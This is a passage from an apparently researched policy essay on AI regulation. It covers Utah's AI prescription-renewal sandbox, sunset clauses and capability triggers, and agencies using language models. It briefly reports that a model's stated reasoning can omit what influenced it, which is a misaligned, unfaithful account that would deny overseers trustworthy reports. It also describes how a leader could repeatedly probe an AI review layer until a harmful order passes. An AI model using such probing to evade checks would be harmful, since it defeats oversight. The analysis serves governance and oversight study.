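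Doctronic's AI may only renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written, and it may not handle controlled substances. In the first phase, a physician reviews every renewal it recommends. In the second, the AI can send renewals directly to a pharmacist. State and federal laws don't technically allow an AI program to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

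TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the results Utah has released from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the rest. Physicians thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed on.

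In about 6.5% of all cases, then, the AI would have renewed a prescription while the physician still had questions. In the second phase, the prescription could have reached the pharmacist before anyone asked them. These patients would not necessarily have come to harm, but a regulator would want to know how often this happens. Doctronic had reported that its AI matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The company did that review itself, on a different task, so the pilot gave officials new evidence.

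Officials have also changed the pilot's terms, which apply only to Doctronic. They removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the company's list. The agreement originally let the whole pilot advance to the second phase after 250 prescriptions, but each group of medications now needs its own 250, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Becker's had already described the limit as 250 per group in January, so this change may only have made the text match what officials intended.

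The office also lists five recent laws it has supported, including the one that created it and others on subjects such as deepfakes and social media data. Only the 2025 law on mental health chatbots closely matches the subject of a known pilot, ElizaChat's. If that pilot led to the law, Utah went from opening its sandbox to changing a general rule in about a year, compared with the four years that GAO found for an average US federal rule. But the office doesn't credit the pilot for the law, and legislators had other reasons to worry about chatbots.

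### AI sandboxes elsewhere

The EU's AI Act required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox by 2 August 2026. A year earlier, only Spain had one running, five countries were setting one up, and sixteen had announced no plans. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) takes these figures from the European Parliament's research service and reports that Spain's sandbox has hosted 12 high-risk systems. The Czech standards agency planned to open a sandbox in August 2026, with free access for start-ups, according to Lupa.cz's *V Česku bude možné už letos testovat umělou inteligenci bez hrozby pokut*.

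The July 2026 amendment that postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems moved the sandbox deadline to 2 August 2027. It also allowed the Commission's AI Office to set up an EU-wide sandbox, according to the law firm CMS. A country that opens its sandbox on the new deadline and runs a year-long test will have its first results in August 2028, four years after the Act came into force.

Spain began a sandbox pilot with the European Commission in October 2022 and presented its first results in the second half of 2023. *Regulatory Sandbox*, an article in a German digital magazine, says that other countries have made little use of that experience. Spain's timing shows that a regulator can produce lessons in about a year, but those lessons do little to help regulators in the other 26 EU countries if they stay in Spain.

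The Commission argues that sandboxes help authorities see which rules need review. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) reads the Commission's September proposal for common principles as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. This may be right, but a test can also show that a rule is too weak, and a regulator that expects only to simplify may overlook that result.

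US Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the bill would let AI developers apply for waivers of federal regulations for up to ten years. Texas, Arizona and Delaware have created sandbox frameworks of their own. In October 2025, the British government proposed an AI Growth Lab, which would extend sandboxes from finance to AI in several other sectors.

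A ten-year waiver lasts 20 times as long as a test in the FCA's sandbox. Few AI products will stay the same for even one year, so officials would learn most of what they could from the original product long before the waiver ended. After that, the waiver would mainly benefit the company holding it.

### The time a test adds

A sandbox can also slow down a rule. In the hypothetical 36-month rulemaking described earlier, analysis took six months. If a 12-month test replaced all of that analysis, the rule would take 42 months. Officials would also need time to negotiate the agreement with the company.

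The test could still be worth it if it made the rule more likely to survive in court. If it raised the chance of survival from 80% to 93%, the 42-month process would take an expected 45 months to produce a lasting rule, the same as in the earlier example. That is a large improvement to expect from one test, though real evidence about how a product behaves might well help an agency defend its reasons.

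An agency could avoid the delay by running the test during the 15 months it spends on analysis and drafting. It would have to leave the tested question open until the results came in. Otherwise, officials would have a reason to play down results that contradicted their finished draft.

The company benefits sooner than the regulator, because it can operate as soon as it signs the agreement. A sandbox can therefore bring a product to market sooner without speeding up rulemaking, and someone who measures only time to market could mistake that for faster regulation.

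### Objections and replies

Regulators may be learning from unusually good firms. Utah requires applicants to show technical expertise, enough money and a plan for managing risks, and in Britain Hellmann and colleagues found that admitted companies were larger than their peers. A good result in the sandbox may not hold once less careful companies enter the market. The regulator can allow for this by putting the sandbox's conditions, such as insurance and regular audits, into the general rule. A bad result is easier to generalise, because if a well-prepared volunteer can't run a product safely, a careless company probably can't either.

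Small tests also miss rare harms. Suppose an AI makes a dangerous error in one of every 1,000 renewals. A review of 250 renewals has a 78% chance of finding no such error, and the regulator would need to review about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the state then allowed a million renewals a year, about 1,000 would contain such an error. Utah reduces this risk by expanding its pilots in stages and excluding controlled substances and emergency care, but those exclusions mean the sandbox provides the least evidence about the most dangerous uses.

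Sandboxes suit products with a defined use and a harm that officials can count. Separate pilots, however many there are, would not show what happens when most pharmacies rely on the same model and it fails everywhere at once. Regulators would also learn little from a pilot with a few hundred patients about a general-purpose model that can break into other companies' computers, as OpenAI's did in July. For frontier models, they need other evidence, such as tests of dangerous capabilities and reports of incidents.

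The product may also change after the test. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warned about "scope creep" in Utah's pilot, according to TechTarget. Once people have accepted an AI system, its vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. Utah's agreements cover one described product and a defined set of tasks, which gives officials a basis for objecting to such changes. A permanent rule would need a similar safeguard, perhaps a requirement to repeat the test after any major change to the model.

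Regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is a more serious danger in a sandbox than in ordinary supervision. Officials help the company design its test, meet it every month and may want the pilot to succeed because they approved it. Utah's office must protect the public, but it also exists to encourage innovation. In April 2026, the state's Medical Licensing Board complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made, and asked the office to suspend the pilot. The office replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation.

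The board has since set up a working group that reviews proposals, and the office now plans to have outside evaluators vet new ones. These are improvements, and it would also help if someone other than the office that approved a pilot judged its results, because that office would have to admit its own mistake if the pilot went badly.

A government can call a waiver an experiment when it only wants to relax a rule. Real experiments also relax rules, because a forbidden product can't be tested otherwise. But in a real experiment, some possible result would lead the government to keep the rule or tighten it. Outsiders can't tell from the agreement whether this is the case unless it specifies that result.

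### Deciding what to test before admitting a firm

A regulator could settle that question by publishing, before it admits any firm, what it wants to learn about the general rule, the measure it will use, and the date on which somebody with the power to change the rule will decide. Committing to these in advance, as Finke and Casper did by registering their hypotheses, would stop officials from choosing a convenient measure after seeing the results.

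For prescriptions, the question might be whether Utah should let any qualified AI renew stable prescriptions without a physician reviewing each one. The measure could be the share of renewals judged unsafe by independent physicians who don't know whether an AI or a person approved them. Utah already expects companies to compare how often physicians disagree with the AI to how often physicians disagree with each other, which is a good start.

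The measure also determines how large the test has to be. If 1% of physicians' renewals are unsafe and officials want to know whether the AI's figure is as high as 2%, they need about 2,300 renewals from physicians and 2,300 from the AI to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A firm that can't supply that many cases can still take part, but officials should then test something that requires fewer cases, such as whether patients understand they are dealing with an AI.

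On the decision date, the legislature or agency would change, tighten or keep the rule and publish its reasons. It could also find the test inconclusive, but it would have to say what further evidence it needed. If it missed the date, the firm's exemption would end, which would give the firm a reason to press for a decision. But a hostile official could then easily end a successful pilot by doing nothing, so the law should let the firm demand a written answer.

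A regulator that ran several such tests could measure its own learning:

| Measure | What the regulator records |
|---|---|
| Completion | Share of tests that led to a decision on the general rule by the promised date |
| Speed | Months from the first application to that decision |
| Surprise | Difference between the results and the forecasts that officials wrote down beforehand |
| Durability | Share of changed rules that still work, without major correction, three years later |

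A high score for surprise would show that officials had learned something they didn't already believe. Judging whether sandboxes save time requires a comparison. A regulator with ten open questions about AI could choose five at random for sandbox tests, handle the other five in the usual way, and compare how long each decision took and how well it lasted. Ten questions are too few for a precise answer, so states or countries would have to pool their results. The EU's governments could include this comparison in their joint guidance on evaluation before most of their AI sandboxes open.

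## Sunset clauses, review dates and triggers

A regulator that sets a rule for AI also has to decide how long to trust its own judgment. A law can provide for later changes in four main ways. The example used here is a rule that makes companies report serious AI failures.

| Device | Example | If nobody acts | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The duty ends after two years unless renewed | The duty ends | People who want to keep it |
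| Mandatory review | An agency must assess the duty after two years | The duty continues, even after a critical review | People who want to change it |
| Updatable threshold | The duty covers models above a certain size, which an agency may change | The old number stays | The agency |
| Trigger | The duty starts once an official finds that AI can do week-long tasks | The duty never starts | The official |

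The default in the third column often determines the outcome, because passing legislation is hard. Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws formally differ only in what happens by default. The House bill on AI safety testing was still far from a vote five months after its sponsors drafted it. If it had been an existing law up for renewal, the same delay would have caused it to expire.

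Recent AI laws use sunset clauses, triggers and regular reviews. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act was due to expire in May 2025, a year after it took effect. Legislators extended it to July 2027 and, in the same session, narrowed its rules on when businesses must tell customers they are dealing with AI. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can change that number without a new law. California's 2025 law on frontier AI has a similar threshold. A state department recommends updates each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

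The International Center for Law & Economics, which also wants Congress to override conflicting state AI laws, asks for sunset clauses and mandatory reviews in all future AI regulations. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes "if-then" triggers that automatically tighten controls when certain capabilities or incidents appear, with reviews every three or six months. Nobody has tested this framework. Xavier also warns that thresholds based on training alone are incomplete, because developers now get large gains from work done after the main training run and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. To correct such a threshold, an agency needs the power to change what the threshold measures as well as its numerical value.

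### Whether an expiry date produces a review

Gersen gives three reasons why temporary laws might lead to better decisions. Legislators know more at renewal than they did at the start. Public alarm about a new risk has had time to fade. And lobbyists who expect to come back have a reason to be honest, since legislators can later punish them for misleading claims. All three seem to apply to AI, where companies know far more than legislators do. But Gersen warns that the benefit could disappear if legislators examine a bill less carefully because it is temporary. Kysar (2011) argues that sunset clauses don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

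The largest trial of sunset clauses took place in the American states. Starting in 1976, about half of them passed laws that ended agencies or regulations unless legislators renewed them after a review. The reviews created a lot of work for agencies and committees, and states soon lost enthusiasm. According to Gersen, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi concluded in 1982 that states had abolished only trivial regulations, which they would probably have repealed anyway. A study of Tennessee was more favourable and found that legislators there reviewed agencies more.

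Jones and Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, report that sunset laws work best when people believe the expiry will happen and when renewal takes a deliberate choice. Otherwise the dates become "symbolic deadlines". Their data covers US states from 1963 to 2022, according to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*. Sunsets for whole agencies had the most consistent benefits, while sunsets for individual rules helped only when legislators did serious oversight. This is discouraging for AI policy, where most proposals concern individual rules. Quandt works at the Cicero Institute. The study also measures economic gains, which are only an indirect sign of how carefully anyone reviewed a rule.

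Sunset clauses have a mixed record in surveillance law. They have forced Congress to debate, but its biggest reform followed a leak rather than a scheduled review. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, put expiry dates on several powers. Congress extended them for three months in late 2005 and renewed most of them in March 2006, after what Gersen calls particularly intense debate. In 2015, Congress used another expiry date to end the bulk collection of phone records that Edward Snowden had exposed two years earlier. The remaining temporary powers lapsed in March 2020 because Congress couldn't agree on a bill.

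*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that returns if the temporary law ends. For most AI laws in the United States, that policy is no rule at all, so a legislator who is content with no rule can let a law expire even if it has worked well. Drafters could change legislators' incentives by choosing what follows expiry. For example, a stricter reporting rule could take effect when the temporary one expires, so that companies as well as safety groups would want a renewal.

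Sunset clauses may still be worth having if they get a law passed. In *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, Fagan and Bilgel (2015) estimated that a sunset clause had an average effect of 60% on a bill's chance of passing in the 2007–2008 Congress, and an effect of about 20% for bills that already had one. Legislators may add sunset clauses to bills that are already in trouble, so Fagan and Bilgel used the number of children each legislator had as a source of variation meant to be unrelated to a bill's prospects. But that number could also be related to a legislator's age or party, which makes the exact percentages hard to trust.

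### The 2025 order on energy rules

In April 2025, President Trump ordered several energy and environmental agencies to put expiry dates on many of their regulations. An agency could extend a regulation only after asking the public about the costs and benefits and finding the extension warranted. The agencies were supposed to adopt these sunset rules by 30 September 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Final Rules to Sunset Certain Energy Regulations* (2025).

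The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission came close to meeting the deadline. In October 2025, FERC gave 53 regulations a conditional expiry date one year after its sunset rule took effect. Most were administrative (Crowell & Moring, *FERC Sunsets 53 Administrative Regulations*), and some were based on policies that had already ended. FERC removed one from the list after an objection. The other 52 were due to expire on 5 December 2026 unless FERC extended them.

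The Department of Energy was slower. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reports that the department issued its sunset rule on 29 May 2026, eight months late. The rule set 21 parts of the department's regulations, on subjects from uranium to research misconduct, to expire after a year. The department expected no controversy and used a shortened procedure that works only if nobody raises a significant objection. Commenters objected, and one argued that the regulations would expire even if the department never held the consultations it had promised. The department withdrew the rule on 9 July, four days before it was due to take effect, and an identical proposal is now going through the normal process.

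Fifteen months after the order, the department had no sunset dates in force under it. The order changed what agencies should do by default, but they first had to make a rule to carry it out, with the usual delays. FERC's quick result suggests that agencies can easily attach expiry dates to regulations few people care about, which is close to what Calabresi found in the states.

### How far AI moves during one term

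How long a clause on AI should last depends partly on how much the technology changes before the next decision. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) over a clause lasting *T* months. METR's original study in March 2025 put the doubling time at about seven months, based on models going back to 2019. According to Newsroom America, METR's chart showed a doubling time of about four months in 2026.

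If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold over a two-year clause. If it doubles every seven months, it grows about 11-fold. Over a five-year clause, the faster rate would produce more than a 32,000-fold increase. Extrapolating that far is close to meaningless, but it shows why a five-year review date offers little protection if the trend holds. A model that can work 64 times as long is not 64 times as risky, though, and some rules, such as a hospital's reporting duty, may need no change at all.

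To keep the growth within a factor of four at the faster rate, a regulator would have to revisit a rule every eight months. The hypothetical US rule described earlier takes 36 months to make. If it expired after 24 months and its replacement also took 36, the agency would have to start work on the replacement a year before the first version came into force. Even if AI cut the process to 17 months, as it might in the hopeful case, work would have to begin seven months into the term. Rules with very short terms therefore need a renewal procedure that is faster than the one used to make them.

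### Duties that wait for AI to do the paperwork

A different proposal ties the start of a law to the progress of AI. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) make it in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper the Institute for Law and AI published in January. They expect AI to take over much of the work of complying with regulation, such as testing models, watching for incidents and filing reports. They build on Ohm (2025), who expects compliance costs to fall close to zero in *Toward Compliance Zero*, but they think more of the cost will remain. For example, AI can't shorten a compulsory six-month wait before a release.

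O'Keefe and Frazier suggest an "automatability trigger", under which some AI safety rules would take effect only once AI can do the compliance work cheaply. Their example is a law against exporting the trained parameters of certain models without permission. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million in computing power to train and that make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Checking for this ability now takes human experts, whom a small company may be unable to afford. The law would therefore take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that there was an automated test that cost at most $10,000 per model and wrongly flagged or cleared no more than 1% of models.

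The two men come from opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, and they present the trigger as a trade. People who want rules immediately agree to wait, and opponents commit to accepting the rules later. The law would also give companies a reason to build compliance tools by creating a market for them.

If rules take effect only once AI can automate compliance, a slowdown in AI development might delay them. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that dangerous capabilities could arrive before the compliance tools, in which case the rules would start too late. In their shorter Lawfare article, *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, they reply that systems too weak to automate compliance probably pose less risk, at least where risk rises with general ability. That argument doesn't cover specialised models, such as a biology model that could help to design a pathogen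 but couldn't automate compliance.

O'Keefe and Frazier also concede that nothing in their sample text forces the Secretary to make the finding, so a hostile administration could delay it. Even a willing Secretary might struggle to make it. To be 95% confident that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, testers would have to try it on about 300 of them without a single miss, and nobody has that many. Testers could make variants of a few dangerous models, but the variants would be too similar to count as separate trials. O'Keefe and Frazier also note that a malicious developer could use an accurate test as a training signal to build the kind of models it detects.

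The simplest fix is a backstop date on which the duty starts if the official has made no finding by then. People who want further delay would have to get the law changed.

### A law revised before it applied

The EU considered a trigger with a backstop for its AI Act. The Act's main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Council of the EU acknowledged in the text amending the Act that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were late. In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the duties start six months after it had confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties would start 12 months after that confirmation, and no later than August 2028.

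Legislators dropped the trigger and kept the latest dates. The duties for stand-alone systems now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned, and those for products on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the EU separated these changes from a larger package and fast-tracked them so that they would apply before the original deadline. They came into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline.

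The amendment took about eight months from proposal to law, compared with roughly three years for the Act itself. Legislators can evidently move quickly when doing nothing would have consequences that they and many companies want to avoid. Here the rules would have applied by default, so people who wanted a delay had to act. The amendment delayed the rules rather than improving them, although it also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. At a four-month doubling time, the 16-month delay allows another 16-fold increase.

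With a fixed date, companies know when to be ready, which a trigger can't offer. But companies that prepared early for August 2026 gained little from doing so, and others may now expect another postponement. Jones and Quandt's point about credible expiry dates applies to starting dates too.

### Choosing a term

Short terms suit decisions that are probably wrong or soon will be. Gersen reasons that when legislators are likely to have chosen well the first time, a second vote takes time and effort and gives opponents another chance to attack the policy, but does little to improve it. This suggests treating the parts of an AI law differently. The principle that companies must report serious failures could last for decades and needs no expiry date, but the list of failures that count, or the size of model the rule covers, may be out of date in a year.

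Each renewal also gives lobbyists another chance to end a law. Suppose a law has a 90% chance of surviving each renewal vote. With a five-year term, it faces one vote in its first ten years, so it has a 90% chance of lasting that long. With a two-year term, it faces four votes, and the chance falls to 66%. Some of those lapses would remove bad laws, but others would happen because supporters were busy or a company had grown richer since the last vote. Repeated votes may make lobbyists more honest, as Gersen hopes, but an AI company that only wants a law to expire can get its way by preventing the vote, without persuading anyone.

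For safety duties, a mandatory review with a required decision is usually better than a sunset clause. The agency would have to issue a reasoned decision by a set date, as it would after a well-designed sandbox test, but the rule would stay in force until it did. An agency might ignore the date, so the law should let outsiders ask a court to order a decision. A sunset clause makes more sense for emergency powers and exemptions from safety rules, because the ordinary protections return when these expire, as already happens with sandbox waivers.

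### Where AI could help with reviews

Reviews take staff time, which partly explains why the states lost interest in them. An office that can finish 12 reviews a year can cover 60 rules every five years. If AI doubled its output, the same staff could cover them every two and a half years. A model could collect incident reports, compare a rule's predicted costs with its actual ones, sort comments, and look for references to technology or laws that no longer exist. Between reviews, it could also monitor for signs that a trigger's condition was close to being met.

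AI could just as easily make renewal more routine. Under the Energy Department's withdrawn rule, the Secretary could have extended a regulation for up to five years with a written determination, which a language model can produce in minutes for any regulation. Writing down expectations for a rule in advance, as suggested for sandbox tests, would help too, because the reviewer would have to compare them with the rule's record rather than just provide a persuasive paragraph.

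Agencies could test a review tool on old sunset reviews, just as they could test a comment-summary tool on an old rulemaking. State auditors and legislative staff have written these reviews since the 1970s, and later events show which of the problems they identified were real.

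## Whether faster institutions decide better and remain legitimate

An institution can gain one of speed, good judgment and legitimacy while losing another. An agency could use a language model to renew all its rules on time and never find out whether any of them work. The US order that shut off two of Anthropic's models worked quickly, but it gave no specific reasons, so the people it affected could hardly judge whether it was fair. South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft AI policy that contained invented citations.

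Anyone can use dates to measure how quickly an institution decides. The quality of its decisions is harder to measure, because outcomes depend partly on luck. The written forecasts suggested for sandbox tests would help, too, if officials also recorded how confident they were. If they make 50 such forecasts at 80% confidence, about 40 should come true. Experts can also grade the reasons for a decision before anyone knows the result, without being told whether AI helped to write them.

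Legitimacy can mean that people accept a decision or that they have good reason to accept it. A survey can measure only whether they accept it. To judge whether they have good reason to, an observer would look at who had a say, whether officials followed a fair procedure, and what the decision achieved, which political scientists call input, throughput and output. In *SLOMODEMO proposal*, a plan for research on democracy in a high-speed society, Kees van Kersbergen complains that earlier work looked almost exclusively at input and throughput and neglected output.

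Researchers could easily test whether people accept decisions made with AI. They could describe the same unwelcome decision, such as a refused permit, to every participant and randomly vary whether an official, an official using a model, or a model alone had made it. They could also vary whether the applicant got a hearing, to see whether that mattered more than who made the decision. The Habermas Machine results are only loosely relevant, because participants who preferred the AI's statements were choosing wording that wasn't binding on anyone.

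### Better information or better excuses

Nicholas Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, makes the optimistic case in the magazine Pax Machina. He defines bureaucracy as "society's system for perceiving, reasoning, deciding, and remembering at scale" and argues that AI can improve these functions. For example, a model might spot a pattern in thousands of incident reports, or find out why an agency chose a safety limit 20 years ago. Caputo also thinks AI could make bureaucracy "scrutable", so outsiders could follow how an agency reached its decision.

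Broughel agrees that AI can make agencies more capable but doubts that they will decide better. He says Caputo has described an agency's production function (what it can produce with its staff and tools) but left out its objective function (what its officials are trying to achieve). If a manager earns promotion by finishing rules on schedule, whether or not they work, better analysis would help that manager defend a rule without changing which rule the manager wanted. The reasoning an agency displays may not be the reasoning it used, so greater scrutability could mean only that its justifications are more convincing.

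He also calls the public parts of rulemaking largely formalities, which seems too strong given his own evidence. In a GAO survey he cites, almost all of 52 program offices reported that comments had led to at least some substantive change in final rules. The offices were describing their own conduct, and the changes may have been small, but White House review also changed most of the rules GAO examined. Outside scrutiny evidently changes agencies' decisions some of the time, so better scrutiny might change them more.

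In a note published with Broughel's essay, Caputo accepts that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reforms are probably necessary, but he replies that AI might create those incentives, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to examine agencies' decisions directly. An official who expects a critic to check every citation in a rule and compare it with every earlier rule has more reason to get it right.

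Some of this is already happening. Guardian Australia, for example, has a program for finding invented references. Jordan Schneider, host of ChinaTalk's *The Agentic State*, says he filed one freedom-of-information request in seven years and then five in two weeks. His guest Luukas Ilves, a former Estonian government technology chief, is optimistic about AI in government, but the discussion also covers the danger that such requests will overwhelm agencies. Judges have also begun to consult models. According to Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), US appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked AI for second opinions on the plain meaning of words in statutes, and judges may have no duty to disclose such use.

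Caputo's answer has two gaps. First, overseers also have incentives, and a congressional committee that likes a rule has little reason to look for its flaws, however easy that becomes. Second, a critic's model can analyze only what the agency wrote down, so it would miss a donor's unrecorded phone call even if that call was the real reason for the rule.

The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026) raises a different problem in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*. When an organisation adds a language model to its procedures, the model replaces steps that people could previously inspect. A supervisor could ask a clerk why she had put two complaints in the same category, but neither users nor engineers can currently trace a model's steps as it works. Schliesser adds that bureaucracies have always produced this kind of opacity, and that managing it is a large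 part of governing. Caputo's point is therefore fair if he is comparing AI with real agencies rather than perfectly transparent ones.

An agency could test whether Caputo or Broughel is closer to the truth by having officials record their preferred option before and after seeing a model's analysis. If Caputo is right, officials should sometimes change their minds, including in favour of options that are awkward for the agency. If Broughel is right, the preambles will improve but the choices will stay the same.

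### Borrowing from administrative law

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on American administrative law for guidance on when people should let AI systems make decisions about governing AI. Legislatures faced a similar problem long before AI, since they delegate power to agencies that know more than they do and may have different goals.

When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and it must be especially explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. By analogy, a regulator could give a model a narrow task with a stated aim and keep some decisions for people. Caputo suggests that these might include critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI.

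Courts often can't judge whether an agency's technical conclusion is correct, so they check whether the agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons. Caputo would ask the same of AI systems and would also require them to consider public comments. Affected people know things the system doesn't, and their participation makes the result more legitimate. He also points out that relying on others' expertise is not always a mistake, since Congress would have to rebuild itself entirely to do the work of its agencies.

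In one of his examples, a model researches and proposes the threshold at which an AI developer must run a full safety evaluation, and an accountable person accepts or rejects it. In another, a model decides where a company's safety testers should look for problems, explains its choices, and needs human approval for any huge shift.

The analogy is weakest on the requirement to give reasons. Caputo hopes that inspecting a model's internal workings and monitoring its written reasoning could eventually give courts better assurance that stated reasons are the true ones than they get from human agencies. But a model's account of its reasoning can leave out what influenced it, as Claude's often did in the tests by Betley and colleagues. Until such techniques are more reliable, requiring a model to give reasons won't show that they are the true ones. A court can also question the officials behind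 a suspicious decision, and Congress can cut their budget. Neither threat does much to deter a model, so the law has to keep a person responsible for what the model does. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and notes that the Supreme Court is reconsidering basic parts of this law.

### A map of what passes review

Procedures that make AI reviewable today could help somebody abuse it later. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) notes that an agency can't defend a model's outputs in court as they stand, because they are uncertain. The agency therefore adds a layer of thresholds, standard reasons and records that turns each output into a decision to approve an action or flag it for further review. The more consistent this layer is, the more easily courts and auditors can spot a departure from it.

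After the government changes, a new leader who wants to use the agency against political opponents can submit a draft order, see that the system flags it, and keep rewording and resubmitting it until it passes. Each attempt reveals more about the boundary between what passes and what doesn't, which Peterson calls the "alignment surface". The leader doesn't need to break the law openly, because many government actions are legally ambiguous and the leader is looking for harmful ones that look compliant.

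Peterson's model of this search comes down to the following formula:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *ρψ*)^(*MN*)

*N* is the number of decision points that use the system, and *M* is the number of versions the leader can try at each. Each version has probability *ρ* of passing review and being able to do serious damage, and probability *ψ* of then surviving long enough to do it. Suppose *ρ* is one in 1,000 and *ψ* is one half. With 20 versions at each of 50 decision points, the leader has a 39% chance of at least one success. If the government extends the system to 200 decision points, the chance rises to 86%. If it keeps 50 points but allows only two versions at each, the chance falls to 5%.

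These inputs are invented, and Peterson offers a theory without data. The formula also treats attempts as independent, but a trick that works in one agency may work in others, which would make things worse. Clearer rules might help by shrinking the ambiguous area.

Human officials get in the way of such a search. They refuse, leak, or interpret the same instruction differently, and a leader has to persuade many of them. Hegemon's newsletter essay *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* describes a Chinese system that cross-checked more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began withdrawing it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. AI systems also still need engineers and data scientists to build and run them, according to the essay. A leader who automates therefore still depends on other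 people, though far fewer of them.

Peterson separates auditability, which helps overseers, from standardisation of the approval boundary, which helps insiders who want to get around it, so he does not conclude that agencies should keep worse records. His safeguards are limits on how many versions an official can submit, a review team independent of the people who carry out the policy, and courts or other bodies that can reverse abuses quickly. These take longer to build than the software. He also expects governments that adopted AI under pressure to undo only part of that adoption afterwards, so they should set the limits before the system spreads.

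### Whether reviewers catch the model's mistakes

All of these safeguards depend on people noticing when a model is wrong. Automation bias makes them less likely to notice, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that this bias persists with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. Its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface design and whether people are accountable for the result.

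*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how often cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the general public followed an AI system's wrong advice on easy questions, which a person working alone would probably have answered correctly. After adjusting for other differences, it estimated that the public followed the bad advice 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%. No other characteristic in the analysis clearly predicted who would make the mistake.

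If a model made 1,000 recommendations to an agency and 50 were wrong, reviewers like the cadets would miss about four of the errors, and reviewers like the public would miss about nine. Review would then be a useful filter, but errors in a draft regulation are rarely as easy to see as the ones in this experiment, so real reviewers would probably miss more.

People can also adopt a system's bias without becoming more accurate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which giving participants a risk score did not make their decisions more accurate. In some conditions, it increased the racial disparity in those decisions because participants anchored on the score. An agency that added human review to correct a biased score would have gained nothing from it.

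*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people who judged the output of an AI system that is usually but not always right, and concludes that giving them meaningful assistance is not a trivial problem. Language models may make helping reviewers harder because their advice, unlike a bare risk score, comes with a fluent explanation. That explanation makes the advice seem more credible, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026).

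The UK's consultation tools provide some reassurance. Scottish officials often corrected Consult's labels, so they were clearly not approving whatever it produced. But they were comparing short labels with short texts, and they had to check every one. Agencies will want to stop checking every output because it takes time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes people who approve each decision ("in the loop"), people who monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong ("on the loop"), and people who set its objectives and review its overall performance ("over the loop"). Oversight from "over the loop" can handle the most cases, but the people in charge learn about harm to individuals late.

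Agencies could match the amount of human review to the stakes, checking every safety requirement but only a sample of comment labels. On a random share of cases, reviewers should record their own answer before they see the model's, because otherwise nobody can tell whether they agree with the model or are deferring to it.

### The case for taking time

Even an agency with accurate models and alert reviewers might decide too fast for a democracy. In *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002), the political theorist William Scheuerman argues that faster technology, faster social and economic change, and a faster pace of daily life together favour ways of adapting a constitution that involve little public participation or deliberation. His later book, *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time*, applies the argument to the separation of powers, whose designers expected the executive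 to act quickly and legislatures and courts to deliberate. When events speed up, power therefore moves to the executive.

If a proposed rule would require hospitals to report serious AI failures within 24 hours, delaying the decision gives small hospitals time to discover that they share an objection and to hire someone to make it. It also allows time to gather evidence, perhaps from a hospital that tries the deadline and finds that its staff file incomplete reports. The delay also helps the losing side accept the result. A hospital that argued for a 72-hour deadline and lost, but got an answer, has some reason to comply and try again later. It would have more reason to sue if it first heard of the rule after it took effect.

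AI can shorten some of this, for instance by helping a small hospital analyse a long proposal in a day instead of a month, but it can't make the hospitals' association meet sooner or the trial produce its results early.

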